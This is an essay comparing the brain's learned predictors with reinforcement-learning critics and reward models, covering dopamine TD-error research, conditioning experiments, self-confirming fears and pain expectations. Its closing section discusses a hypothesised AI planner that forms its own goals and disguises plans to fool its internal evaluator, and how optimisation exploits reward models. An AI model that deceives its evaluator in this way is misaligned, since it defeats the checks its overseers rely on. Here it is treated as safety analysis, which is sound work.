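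In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, who leads the AI company SSI, told Patel about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks. Patel suggested that the man had lost something like a value function. Sutskever agreed that emotions should be "some kind of a value function thing", but added that machine learning has no great analogy for them. He later said that emotions may modulate the human value function in a way that evolution hardcoded. He also called it "really mysterious" how evolution gave people social desires, which Marblestone thinks Byrnes's predictors can explain. These are informed opinions about what the predictors do, but they add no new evidence about where the training signal comes from.

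### Dopamine and the TD error

The best evidence that the brain bootstraps comes from dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Wolfram Schultz recorded these neurons in monkeys that received juice after a cue, and in 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the neurons' firing matches the TD error. *The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system* summarizes the pattern. The neurons normally fire about four or five times a second, and they fire faster after an unexpected reward. Once a cue reliably predicts the reward, they respond to the cue instead of the reward. If the predicted reward doesn't come, they fire more slowly than normal.

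With a reward of 1 and no discounting, the TD error, r + V(s′) − V(s), has the same pattern:

| Event | TD error |
|---|---|
| Unexpected reward | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Cue that predicts the reward | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Predicted reward arrives | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Predicted reward fails to arrive | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The response to the cue occurs before any reward arrives, so the error comes entirely from the new estimate. A predictor that compared its output only with real rewards would have no error at that point.

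Later recordings in monkeys matched the theory in more detail. *Updating dopamine reward signals*, a 2013 review, describes a multistep task in which the discounted sum of future rewards was highest in the middle. The neurons' responses followed the difference between this sum and the animal's prediction, which favors the textbook sum over Byrnes's switch, at least for these neurons in this task. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that when monkeys chose between options, some responses matched the reward the animal was about to choose, while others matched the best reward on offer. This matters because only a target based on the best option contains the maximum that causes maximization bias.

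Dopamine recordings are easy to misread, however. A neuron that fires five times a second can slow by at most five spikes a second but can speed up by much more. Suppose a reward comes half the time, so that the prediction errors are 0.5 and −0.5 and should average zero. If the drop in firing is only a quarter as large as the rise, the recorded average is about 0.19. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, showed that averaging such lopsided signals over many trials can produce a gradual ramp, which other researchers had interpreted as a separate signal of uncertainty.

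These recordings show that dopamine neurons behave as if they signalled TD errors, but not that the response to a cue trains any earlier prediction.

### When a light predicts a tone

Second-order conditioning tests whether one learned prediction can train another. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* (Seitz, Blaisdell and Sharpe, 2021) describes how an animal first learns that a tone predicts food. Experimenters then play the tone after a light, and the animal begins to respond to the light too, although food never followed the light.

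TD learning explains this easily because the tone's value enters the target for the light. A predictor trained only on food would have a target of 0 for the light and learn nothing. *Higher-Order Conditioning With Simultaneous and Backward Conditioned Stimulus* describes this as a notable success for TD learning over the older Rescorla-Wagner model, which has difficulty explaining it.

*How common is a common error term?* describes a pigeon experiment that supports a more specific prediction. The birds learned that a red light on a key predicted food, and then that another cue, a clicking sound or a diffuse houselight, predicted the red light. The researchers then presented a white light with this cue, followed by the red light. A comparison group received the same treatment with an untrained cue, and these birds learned about the white light faster. In TD terms, if the red light is worth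 1 and γ is 0.9, a click that already has a value of 0.9 leaves no error to drive learning about the white light, while an untrained click leaves an error of 0.9.

Second-order conditioning could also occur because the light reminds the animal of the tone, and the tone reminds it of food, without the light gaining any value. Sensory preconditioning shows that animals can connect memories in this way. Experimenters pair the light with the tone before the tone has predicted food. The tone has no value at that stage, so under simple TD learning the light should gain none. Yet animals respond to the light once they learn that the tone predicts food.

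Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, tested whether rats would work to produce a cue for its own sake, which is called conditioned reinforcement. The rats worked for cues from ordinary and second-order conditioning, but not for a cue from sensory preconditioning. Second-order conditioning therefore seems to give a cue its own value, as bootstrapping would. But it demonstrates only one link, and that link is fragile because the tone no longer brings food while it is being paired with the light. The tone therefore loses value, and if the pairings continue, the light should lose value too.

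In *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors*, Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) used light-sensitive proteins to suppress dopamine activity in rats at the start of a cue that predicted reward. If the dopamine response to that cue trains earlier predictions, suppressing it should prevent second-order conditioning, and they found that it did.

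The experimenters also used blocking to rule out that the dopamine response carries the prediction itself rather than a prediction error. In blocking, a rat that already knows a tone predicts food learns little about a new cue presented with the tone, because the food is no surprise. If the dopamine response to the tone carried the prediction, suppressing it would make the food surprising again, and the rat would learn about the new cue. Suppression did not have this effect, so the response works as an error.

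This is strong evidence that the brain can bootstrap across one link. But dopamine errors may train more than values. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues, 2020), stimulating dopamine neurons let rats learn about a cue when blocking would normally have prevented it, yet the cue gained no value. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information beyond value* (2025) reviews this line of research. Suppressing dopamine could therefore have prevented the rats from learning that one cue follows another, as well as from passing value between the cues.

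### Does the prediction move back in time?

One-step TD learning also predicts that during training the error will move gradually from the reward back through the moments in between to the cue. Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported such a shift in 2022 in the dopamine responses of mice learning to associate an odor with water. Medical Xpress (2022) quotes their conclusion that the results establish a "long-sought link" between dopamine activity and TD learning.

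The shift supports bootstrapping through intermediate moments, but failing to find it would not have ruled out TD learning. A learner that uses longer returns or one of Byrnes's long-lasting concepts can pass value to the cue without the error moving back through those moments.

An earlier mouse experiment fits simple TD learning less well. In a simple TD model, a single growing prediction increases the response to the cue and reduces the response to the reward at the same time. In *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling in ventral and posterior striatum in mice*, the dopamine response to a predicted reward fell within a single session, but the response to the odor that predicted it took weeks of training to develop. The mice were licking in anticipation long before the odor response developed.

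PVLV (primary value, learned value), a model Randall O'Reilly and colleagues published in 2007, uses two systems instead. The primary value system learns to expect a reward at the time it normally arrives, and cancels the dopamine response to it. The learned value system learns which cues accompany reward, and produces the dopamine response to those cues. Because the systems learn separately, one can learn much faster than the other.

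PVLV also avoids the chain of predictions by training its learned value system on the reward itself when the reward is present or expected, not on the system's own next estimate. It can do this because activity caused by the cue lasts until the reward arrives. O'Reilly and colleagues assign ordinary and second-order conditioning to different parts of the brain, whereas a single TD learner would use the same mechanism for both. They cite evidence that brain damage can impair one kind of conditioning without the other.

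PVLV therefore explains the difference in timing better than simple TD learning does, but it explains the gradual shift less well. If the brain works like PVLV, its reward predictors are closer to supervised predictors than to critics, even though the same dopamine neurons respond to cues.

### Looking back from the reward

Huijeong Jeong and colleagues made the most direct challenge to TD learning in 2022, in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. Their algorithm, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), learns by looking backwards when something important happens, such as a reward. It compares how often a cue came before such rewards with how often the cue occurs in general. If a tone preceded 80% of rewards but only 10% of randomly chosen moments, the large difference suggests that the tone causes the reward, and the algorithm converts this into a prediction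 of reward after the tone.

These calculations use events that happened, so the learner doesn't train on its own estimate of what will come next. A cue can also become important enough to start a backward search, which is how the algorithm accounts for second-order conditioning. Jeong and colleagues ran eight tests in mice and reported that in each test, every animal's results contradicted the TD account and agreed with their algorithm.

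Later results are mixed. In one experiment, mice learned that an odor predicted a reward, and researchers then gave them extra rewards. Licking and the dopamine response to the odor both decreased when the extra rewards came without warning, but neither changed when another cue announced them. This conflicts with ANCCR, but TD learning can explain it if the wait between trials counts as a situation with its own value. If the odor predicts 1 point and waiting is worth 0, the odor causes an error of 1. If unannounced rewards then raise the value of waiting to 0.4, the error drops to 0.6. When a cue announces the extra rewards, most of their value goes to that cue instead of to waiting.

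The explanation depends on how the modeller divides time into situations, and this flexibility makes TD learning hard to refute. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* used TD models to reproduce dopamine signals in a task where mice had to act. Dopamine fell by different amounts depending on whether the mouse had caused the reward to be missing or the experimenters had withheld it.

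ANCCR also correctly predicted when dopamine would ramp up as an animal gets closer to a reward. The algorithm implied that ramps should occur when rewards and cues come in quick succession, and *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* found them only when the interval between trials was short compared with the trials themselves. Ramps are also compatible with TD learning, because a value that rises faster and faster produces a growing error, but TD learning did not predict that they would depend on the interval between trials.

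### A TD calculation in the brain's wiring

In the preprint *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for the subtraction itself in experiments on 74 mice. They first replaced natural rewards with direct stimulation of dopamine fibers in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. One odor came before stimulation in 75% of its trials, and another never did.

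In five mice, dopamine gradually began to rise after the odor and to dip when the stimulation did not come. Three control mice showed neither change. The effects were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water, and an earlier report had not found this pattern. The training had also strengthened the odor response of striatal neurons with the D1 dopamine receptor. These neurons stayed active until the stimulation was due, as neurons encoding a value estimate would.

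The researchers then stimulated D1 neurons directly in untrained mice, in seven patterns. With no reward, the TD error is γV(s′) − V(s). If stimulation raises V from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, the error should be 0.9 at the start, −0.1 while the stimulation continues and −1 when it stops. As predicted, dopamine rose at the start, settled slightly below normal and dropped sharply at the end. A model with a single TD calculation explained 81% of the variation in data not used to fit it, and more complicated models did no better.

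Campbell and colleagues temporarily silenced this part of the striatum in trained mice to check that the circuit matters for natural rewards. Dopamine then responded less to an odor that predicted water and much more to the water that followed, as if the mice no longer expected it. Together, these results show that the brain has the wiring to compare successive estimates, which a bootstrapping learner needs. They don't show how much of natural learning depends on this wiring, and the researchers say natural behavior involves additional circuits.

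Campbell and colleagues also used the same dopamine neurons' responses to estimate discounting, which Byrnes leaves out of his model for simplicity. They estimated a discount factor (γ) of 0.53 per second, while earlier studies had found 0.56 and about 0.9. A reward 30 seconds away has about 4% of its full weight at 0.9, but only about five billionths at 0.53. If the circuit that makes someone climb the stairs for a sweater discounted as steeply as these neurons, a value passed back step by step would be far too small to notice.

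Dopamine neurons may differ in how steeply they discount future rewards. Neuroscience News' *Brain’s Reward Center Tracks Not Just What, But When Rewards Arrive* describes recordings in which individual neurons had their own discount factors, which were correlated across two tasks. Discounting would also make the prediction in Byrnes's loop fade slowly when the situation stays the same, even without an override. If γ were 0.9 per step, an output of 10 would have a target of 9.

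### Evidence from a bodily reaction

Almost all of this evidence concerns reward, so it applies to the valence predictor much more than to predictors of bodily reactions. An exception is *Parabrachial Calca neurons mediate second-order conditioning*, which studied freezing, an innate fear reaction, in mice. The mice first learned that one cue predicted something unpleasant, and then that a tone predicted that cue. During the second stage, the researchers silenced neurons with a drug in the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem region that relays pain and other warnings.

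The drug didn't change how much the mice froze during the pairings, but the next time they heard the tone, they froze 44.2% less than control mice. This suggests that the learned cue had reactivated a brainstem warning signal, which then helped train the reaction to the tone. In Byrnes's loop, a learned prediction similarly has to go down to the brainstem and return as a training signal.

More than half of the freezing remained, either because the drug didn't silence the neurons completely or because the mice also learned by another route. The experiment also doesn't show that the signal returned to the same predictor that had caused it. Reactions other than freezing would need their own tests, because the hardwired circuitry might defer to a predictor of danger for many seconds but to a predictor of salivation hardly at all.

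## If brain predictors are critics, which errors would they inherit?

A critic's errors grow or persist only under certain conditions, and the circuit that Steven Byrnes proposes meets some of those conditions but not others. In this circuit, a predictor's own output serves as its training signal except when innate circuitry overrides it.

### Keeping the thoughts that score well

Maximization bias enters Q-learning because the target uses the highest estimate among the available actions. The target for Byrnes's valence predictor is instead the valence of the thought the person actually has next. If thoughts came to mind regardless of their estimated valence, the noise in the estimates would average out.

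But people tend to keep thoughts with positive valence and drop those with negative valence, so the predictor disproportionately overrates the thoughts that supply its targets. The size of the resulting bias depends on how the brain selects thoughts. Suppose every thought has a true value of 0, each estimate contains standard normal noise, and an override of 0 replaces the next estimate at one step in ten. If the brain always picked the best of ten thoughts, the average overestimate would settle at 9 × 1.54 = 13.9. Q-learning with γ = 0.9 gives the same result, because discounting limits the build-up just as overrides do.

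Now suppose the brain keeps any thought with an estimate above 0. At first it keeps half of them, and the noise in those averages 0.80. As the estimates rise, more thoughts pass the cutoff, so selection adds less to the overestimate. The overestimate settles at about 1.4, when the brain keeps 92% of its thoughts. A fixed cutoff therefore limits the bias it causes, but comparing rival plans doesn't, because raising every estimate equally leaves the ranking unchanged.

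People probably do both. Someone may drift from thought to thought for most of the afternoon and then weigh the gym against an evening of television. The evidence on targets is also mixed, since some dopamine responses in monkeys followed the chosen reward and others followed the best one on offer. *Enhancing reinforcement learning models by including direct and indirect pathways improves performance* notes that Q-learning models explain many behaviors that depend on the striatum, such as adapting when reward probabilities switch. But trials in such tasks often end after one choice, which leaves no next action to maximize over. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the brain uses a maximum.

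### Untried actions and long plans

Unlike an offline critic, an animal can usually try the actions it overrates, which limits extrapolation error. If someone expects too much from a restaurant, eating there once corrects the expectation.

When the brain extrapolates, we should expect its overestimates to be corrected fairly soon and its underestimates to last for years. Someone who expects to hate parties stays at home, so the valence predictor never receives an override from a party. People can also avoid experiences on purpose. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes says that he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted, so his valence predictor can't learn from the pleasure of smoking.

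Long plans are a problem for a critic because errors add up along the chain of targets. If each of the 2,000 steps in the ten minutes before lunch contributed an independent error of about 0.1, the total error would typically be about 4.5. But if the idea "I'm getting lunch" covers most of the wait, and the prediction passes through only five changes of situation, the total is about 0.2. The brain would inherit this problem mainly when no single idea connects a plan to its outcome.

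### How often must overrides come?

Divergence requires shared weights, bootstrapping and a mismatch between the situations the critic trains on and those its policy produces. The brain probably has shared weights, since the striatum receives input from all of the cortex and the same cortical neurons can be active in many situations. Byrnes's circuit bootstraps between overrides. A mismatch can arise even during ordinary behavior, because the predictor may learn in one situation and not in the next.

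The two-state example with outputs w and 2w can illustrate this. State A leads to state B, there is no discounting, and an override R follows B on a fraction p of passes. We assume the predictor makes no update at B on the other passes, either because the situation stays the same or because learning pauses. The correct output in both states is then R, the next override.

At A, the target is 2w and the output is w, so the error is w. When an override follows B, the error there is R − 2w. It changes the weight twice as much as an equal error at A would, because B's output is twice the weight. The expected change in w on each pass is therefore proportional to

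w + 2p(R − 2w) = 2pR + (1 − 4p)w

Learning is stable only if p is greater than 1/4. Otherwise the updates at A push w up faster than the overrides can pull it down. Even above 1/4, the predictor can settle far from the truth:

| Share of passes with an override | Final output at A | Final output at B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.67R | 1.33R |
| 50% | R | 2R |
| 30% | 3R | 6R |
| 26% | 13R | 26R |
| 25% or less | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

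The threshold of 1/4 is specific to this example and is not an estimate for the brain. If A and B had separate weights, both outputs would reach R for any p above zero. Discounting also helps by lowering the threshold to (2γ − 1)/4, which is 0.2 for γ = 0.9. If the two states are a second apart, the factor of 0.53 per second that Campbell and colleagues estimated in mice gives a threshold of 0.015. If the training signal were a weighted average, as Byrnes expects, and the innate signal always supplied 20% of A's target, the threshold would be 0.15.

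Neurons also can't fire arbitrarily fast, so a brain predictor would saturate instead of diverging. Suppose no output can exceed 10, R is 4 and overrides follow 10% of passes. If errors at B still change the weight when B's output is at its limit, B stays at 10 and A settles at 8.8. Both outputs are steady but more than twice what they should be, so a researcher who looked only for runaway growth would miss the problem.

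A predictor can also receive a signal that learning cannot correct. In David Redish's 2004 model of addiction, a drug causes a dopamine signal that predictions cannot cancel, so the drug's learned value keeps rising.

### Predictions that confirm themselves

The failure most specific to Byrnes's circuit is an error that persists without growing. In defer-to-predictor mode, the predictor's output is its own target, so a wrong prediction stays the same as long as the situation doesn't change.

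Byrnes's example is a fear of spiders. If the idea of a spider causes strong physiological arousal, nothing in the brain provides the ground truth that garden spiders are harmless. The innate circuitry passes on the prediction, the body becomes aroused, and the arousal matches the prediction. Byrnes says the prediction may survive thousands of repetitions. It can also spread, because the strong arousal predicted for the spider becomes the target for whatever came before it, such as opening the door of the garden shed.

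He connects this to "trapped priors", a term that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander introduced in 2021. In Alexander's account, perception mixes raw sensation with expectation, so someone with a severe fear of dogs who sits in a room with a calm Rottweiler still finds the experience terrifying, and learns from the terror instead of from the dog's behavior.

A simple formula shows when this would trap a belief. Let S be how threatening the dog's behavior really is, E the expected threat, and ω the weight of expectation in perception. The perceived threat is

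P = (1 − ω)S + ωE

If the person then moves the expectation a fraction α of the way towards P, the change is

α(P − E) = α(1 − ω)(S − E)

Expectation therefore multiplies the learning rate by 1 − ω. With α = 0.1, a mistaken fear halves after about 8 encounters if ω = 0.2, and after about 690 if ω = 0.99. The fear is permanent only if ω = 1, as it is in defer-to-predictor mode. Alexander suspects that priors are trapped only relative to the evidence people ordinarily encounter, which would correspond to an ω just below 1.

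The formula doesn't support Alexander's claim that hours in a room with a friendly Rottweiler can leave a phobic person more afraid than before. P always lies between S and E, so a calm dog can make fear decline more slowly but can't increase it. Critics of his essay also doubted that a slightly faulty way of combining evidence could leave someone more afraid.

An interaction between two predictors could explain it. In Byrnes's theory, the innate circuits that issue overrides also receive the outputs of other predictors. Someone alone in bed can think of a joke and laugh, and the laughter causes a positive override although nothing good has happened. Similarly, a self-confirming prediction of arousal could cause real panic, which could cause a negative override for the valence predictor. The person would then learn that being near dogs is bad, even if the arousal predictor hadn't changed.

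### Fifteen minutes on a ladder

Byrnes's best example of an override correcting such a prediction comes from the psychiatrist David Burns. In high school, Burns wanted to join the stage crew, but he was afraid of heights. His drama teacher put a 12-foot ladder in the middle of the stage and told him to stand at the top until the fear went away. Burns stood there in terror for more than ten minutes. Then the fear suddenly vanished, and he went on to love climbing ladders.

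In Byrnes's account, the view from the ladder hardly changed, so the fear predictor kept receiving its own output as its target. After about 15 minutes, innate circuitry overrode the predictor and shut the reaction down, because nothing was happening and panic uses a lot of energy. If the predictor's output was still 9 and the override was 0, the error was suddenly large, and the predictor learned to predict calm at the top of a ladder.

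This account predicts that a person who climbs down after five minutes will learn nothing, however many times they repeat the climb. If fear instead weakened because the expected harm didn't come, as in ordinary extinction, each safe minute should help a little, so three five-minute climbs should do roughly as much as one of fifteen minutes. Byrnes also expects the time after the fear ends to matter. If someone had taken Burns off the ladder a split second after he became calm, Byrnes would be less confident that the lesson would last, although the brain might learn more by replaying the memory later.

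Burns's sudden relief fits an override better than it fits gradual extinction. But this is his memory of a single event in high school, and he also had 15 minutes of evidence that he wasn't going to fall.

The story also conflicts with Alexander's view of flooding, the immediate exposure of a person to what they fear most. Alexander says flooding didn't really work, and that therapists now begin with pictures of dogs, then a caged puppy, and only much later a large dog. He suggests that the brain gives raw sensation less weight when an experience is unbearable. In the formula, ω would then rise with fear, and a picture would be a good starting point because it causes too little fear to outweigh the evidence. If both accounts are right, flooding may work only when a person stays long enough for the innate circuitry to end the reaction, and may do harm when they leave in a panic.

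### Expecting pain

Experiments on pain have tested self-reinforcing expectations directly. In 2018, Jepma, Koban and colleagues taught people to associate cues with pictures of high or low temperatures, then showed them the cues before applying painful heat. According to the university association AAU, the heat was unrelated to the preceding cue, and the hottest setting felt like holding a hot cup of coffee.

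People reported more pain after the high-temperature cues, and their brains' pain responses also shifted towards what they expected. The reported pain then predicted what they expected from the next cue of the same kind, creating a feedback loop. After a high cue, they adjusted their expectations more when the heat was worse than expected than when it was milder, while after a low cue they adjusted more when it was milder. The University of Amsterdam's *Expectations influence both pain perception and learning about pain* (2018) quotes Jepma's example of a surgery patient who expects walking to hurt, finds that it doesn't, and dismisses this as a coincidence instead of a sign of recovery.

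*Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* (Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mere suggestion could have the same effect. Before each stimulus, 111 participants saw ten dots that supposedly showed how earlier participants had rated it. The dots were actually random, with a high or low average. Participants rated how much pain they expected, received heat of 48, 49 or 50 °C, and rated the pain they felt. In two other tasks, they judged the pain of people in videos and the mental effort of rotating objects.

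High dots raised the ratings in all three tasks. The effect shrank modestly over three days but was still substantial after as many as 72 trials. The researchers estimated the weight of expectation relative to the stimulus in each rating. This weight, which corresponds to ω in the formula above, was 0.21 for pain, 0.16 for other people's pain and 0.22 for effort.

A weight of 0.21 is too small to sustain a false expectation by itself. If people moved their expectations 30% of the way towards the pain they felt, the difference in expected pain between the two cues would shrink by about 24% each time they saw both, and less than 1% of it would remain after 18 rounds. Yazdanpanah and colleagues likewise argue that biased perception slows the correction but can't prevent it unless perception depends purely on expectation, which they consider implausible.

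Uneven learning can keep the expectations apart. Suppose the heat is equally likely to deserve a rating of 40, 50 or 60. After a high cue, a person moves 60% of the way towards pain that is worse than expected but only 20% towards pain that is milder. (These rates are made up.) The upward and downward changes balance when the expectation E satisfies

0.6 × (60 − E) = 0.2 × [(E − 50) + (E − 40)]

which gives E = 54. By the same reasoning, the low cue settles at 46. The expectations therefore stay 8 points apart forever, although the cues contain no information, and with ω = 0.21 this makes the pain itself differ by about 1.7 points. If the person learned at a rate of only 5% from milder pain, the expectations would settle at about 58 and 42. In this model the error is permanent but limited, since an expectation that starts within the range of the heat never leaves it.

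The data fit this pattern. In all three tasks, participants learned more from outcomes that agreed with the cue. Of the nine models compared, the best had separate learning rates for confirming and disconfirming outcomes. It also let the pain on one trial affect the expectation on the next, regardless of the cue.

The same bias appears when people choose between options with different payoffs. In the two experiments of *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, people with a stronger bias were more likely to favor one of two equally good options. They also made fewer correct choices after the better and worse options switched places, with correlations of −0.66 and −0.47.

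The pain results have other explanations. Participants believed the dots showed other people's ratings of the same stimulus, and anyone who kept believing this had good reason to expect more pain after high dots. For the video and effort tasks, a model with no learning described some participants better than the winning model did. People may also have adjusted their ratings without feeling any different, though this is less likely in the 2018 experiments, which also found changes in brain activity.

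*Dynamic learning of the meaning of information changes pain perception* reports that a model in which people revise each cue's meaning from trial to trial best explained pain ratings. This is evidence against fixed beliefs, but people could still revise their beliefs unevenly. The effects can also outlast a single session. *Self-Selected Versus Assigned Emotion Regulation in Pain Expectancy* cites research in which they lasted up to a week.

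None of these experiments tests pure self-confirmation, because every trial included real heat, which innate circuitry could respond to. They show that false expectations can survive even when every trial provides evidence. They should survive more easily when there is no evidence, as Byrnes supposes for the fear of spiders, but that case needs separate experiments.

Asthma may come closer. Andy Clark's *Hacking the Predictive Mind* (2024) describes attacks that reflect expectation instead of the current state of the lungs, and reports estimates that 15% to 60% of sufferers have them. They typically happen where the person has had an attack before, and each new attack seems to confirm that the place is dangerous.

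Treatments for such cycles try to increase the influence of the evidence. In pain reprocessing therapy, patients learn that chronic pain can be a false alarm and gradually do more despite it. Clark reports large and lasting improvements in 73% of cases, but calls the evidence preliminary. Paying attention to the body may also help. Johnston, Atlas and Wager (2012), in *Opposing Effects of Expectancy and Somatic Focus on Pain*, found that it reduced pain from heat, especially when people expected a lot of pain. Distraction may therefore be counterproductive for people who expect severe pain.

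### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

Engineers often train two critics and use the lower estimate to limit overestimation. The brain may also carry more than one estimate of value. In distributional reinforcement learning, some predictors learn faster from positive errors and others from negative ones. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A predictor that learns three times as fast from positive errors settles at 7.5, while one with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. The two estimates average to 5, the mean reward, and the gap between them shows that the reward varies.

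Adam Lowet and colleagues proposed in 2025 that opposing populations of neurons in the striatum carry such optimistic and pessimistic estimates. Earlier work is broadly consistent with this. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons* found that dopamine signals resembled TD errors throughout the striatum, but with a positive or negative bias that depended on the region. Shin, Kim and Jung (2018), in *Differential coding of reward and movement information*, recorded from the striatum's two main output pathways in mice and found that as reward value increased, activity tended to rise in the direct pathway and fall in the indirect one. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* describes a model in which the two pathways together learn the mean and spread of an action's rewards.

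The brain might use these estimates more flexibly than an engineer who always takes the lower one. Jaskir and Frank (2023), in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency*, built a model in which one pathway emphasizes an action's good outcomes, the other emphasizes its bad ones, and dopamine amplifies whichever pathway suits the environment. But *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* points out that the two pathways are often active together despite their opposite effects on behavior, which is hard to explain with standard models.

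Even if the brain keeps both kinds of estimate, they would protect it from only some of a critic's errors. The gap between 7.5 and 2.5 reflects how much known outcomes vary, but an offline critic needs a signal that it has no data. For an action someone has never tried, the two estimates could be close together and both wrong.

They also wouldn't prevent self-confirmation. If each predictor received its own output as its target, neither would have any error to learn from. If both received their average, 5, the optimistic estimate would fall to 5 and the pessimistic one would rise to 5. The average would stay at 5 even if that was wrong, and the information about how much the outcome varies would be lost.

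## If brain predictors are reward models, which errors would they inherit?

A reward model does damage when something searches for inputs that the model overrates and nothing corrects the model in time. A brain predictor can fail in the same way only if its output helps produce a reward, or if the brain uses it in situations where it receives no training. Steven Byrnes's theory contains an example of each case.

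### Predictors that help to issue a reward

Byrnes's *A Theory of Laughter* proposes that a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus or brainstem makes us laugh when there is some evidence that the stakes are high, such as the signals that make the heart race, and stronger evidence that we are safe. A toddler whose father chases her around the sofa has both, so she laughs. If the evidence of safety were weaker than the evidence of danger, she would scream. Byrnes thinks laughter evolved as a signal of play, which lets young animals practice fighting and fleeing without starting a real fight.

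In a chase, innate circuits can detect some of the danger directly, for example from a sudden movement, but no hardwired circuit can interpret the words in a conversation. Byrnes lists embarrassment, surprise, threats to status and broken taboos among the sources of arousal in conversation, and in his theory these would have to reach the brainstem through learned predictors. Laughter then causes a positive override of valence. The predictors of arousal and safety therefore help determine a reward, as a reward model does, while the valence predictor learns to predict that reward, as a critic does.

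An override usually corrects a predictor from outside, but this one depends on other predictors' outputs. Suppose the valence predictor predicts a reward of 2 from a remembered joke, and the laughter produces 6. Learning then raises the prediction towards 6, which makes it more accurate, even though the reward came from thoughts alone.

This laughter circuit illustrates how predictors could feed a reward, but the evidence that it exists is thin. Byrnes says that it fits the cases of laughter he knows, but he hasn't identified the neurons. He expects to explain some counterexamples by adding other signals that suppress laughter, such as anger, and he concedes that a skeptic could fairly accuse him of special pleading.

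### A detector trained only when people are present

Byrnes also proposes that the brain has a learned detector of other people. Innate circuits train it only in certain situations, such as when we can see or hear someone. The brain then uses it in other situations, such as when we think about a friend in another city, so that social instincts can respond to the thought.

This arrangement works only if learning stops, or nearly stops, when nobody is there. Suppose the detector's output is 8 when someone thinks of an absent friend. The usual training signal would set a target of 0, because the friend isn't there. If each thought moved the output a tenth of the remaining distance towards 0, the output would be below 1 after 20 thoughts, and the detector would hardly respond to the friend as a person.

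The same protection also preserves the detector's mistakes. If the detector also outputs 8 for a stuffed animal or a character in a novel, nothing lowers that output, so someone could get part of the satisfaction of company while alone. The detector is the closest match in Byrnes's theory to a reward model in RLHF.

### What does the optimizing?

In Byrnes's theory, the closest thing to a policy is a thought generator, mostly in the cortex. It proposes thoughts, and the person keeps or drops each one according to its valence.

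Choosing among imagined plans can be a mild form of optimization. By the formula for best-of-n sampling, choosing the best of ten plans for Saturday corresponds to a KL divergence of 1.4. But if a thought takes 0.3 seconds, an hour of daydreaming contains 12,000 thoughts, and choosing the best of those corresponds to about 8.4, not far below the highest value in Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment. The comparison is rough because the formula assumes independent samples, and each thought grows out of the one before. A person who keeps improving a promising fantasy may search more effectively than they would by independent sampling, but someone who keeps returning to the same fantasy searches less.

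The optimizer can also be someone other than the person whose predictors are being optimized against. A comedian who tries fifty jokes on small audiences and keeps the five that get the most laughs selects for whatever activates other people's predictors. Horror directors do much the same. Byrnes points out that a scary movie can set off a fight-or-flight reaction in a person who knows there is nothing to worry about.

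### Can overrides keep up?

Suppose a predictor overrates some kind of plan by e, and a person keeps trying plans of that kind. An override follows a fraction p of the attempts, and each override removes a fraction α of the remaining error. After n attempts, the expected error is

e(1 − αp)ⁿ

and the overestimates on all attempts add up to e/(αp).

With e = 8 and α = 0.5, an override after every attempt reduces the error to 1 after three attempts, and the total is 16. If an override follows one attempt in ten, the error takes 41 attempts to fall below 1, and the total is 160. If there are no overrides (p = 0), the error never shrinks. This is the case for a reward model between rounds of labelling and for the person-detector when nobody is present.

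Brain predictors should therefore resist exploitation well when a person can quickly test a plan, but poorly when the result comes years later or the person enjoys the plan only in imagination. Overrides also correct one error at a time, so a person who always pursues the plan with the highest forecast will move from one overrated plan to the next. However, a correction may carry over to plans with similar elements.

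Laughter is harder to classify because the override can come from a mistaken prediction. Some correction may still occur, because if the arousal predictor learns that nothing alarming follows a certain punchline, the evidence of danger weakens and the joke stops being funny. Jokes do wear out, but this is weak support because any theory in which surprise matters predicts the same.

### Would a planner look for plans that fool its evaluator?

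A capable planner might deliberately deceive the valence predictor, not just stumble on its errors. A reader raised this worry with Byrnes in a discussion of AI systems organized like his model of the brain. The thought generator supplies most of such a system's ability, and nobody understands in detail how it works. A second planner with its own goals could form inside it, learn what the valence predictor rewards, and disguise its plans to match. The reader argued that this could be fatal even if the innate rewards were good and the predictor estimated them accurately.

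Byrnes replied that this is a more exotic failure than the one he works on. In his central case, the planner plans, the critic evaluates, the world model predicts, and the system still produces a plan to kill us. He thinks a hidden second planner is unlikely because an algorithm designed to learn a world model searches among plausible models of the world, not among all possible computer programs. Learning a second planner would also be very inefficient, since the designers had already supplied one.

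The reader then proposed a more ordinary route, in which a system often does better after asking what its goals are and checking whether a plan would achieve them. The valence predictor is too simple to follow this reasoning, but it could learn to rate plans by the reasoning's conclusions. In time it might only pass those conclusions on, and the goals assumed in the reasoning would then control the system.

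Byrnes agrees that the predictor doesn't understand plans. He compares it to a big table that scores each element of a thought as good or bad and roughly adds up the scores. "Eating candy" might contribute +5 and "standing up while tired" −3, so the person gets up. If exhaustion changes the −3 to −6, the total is −1 and a different thought takes over. In Byrnes's model, the conclusion that a plan will fail is another element with a score learned from experience. His reply explains how reasoning can influence valence, but it doesn't rule out that this influence becomes very large.

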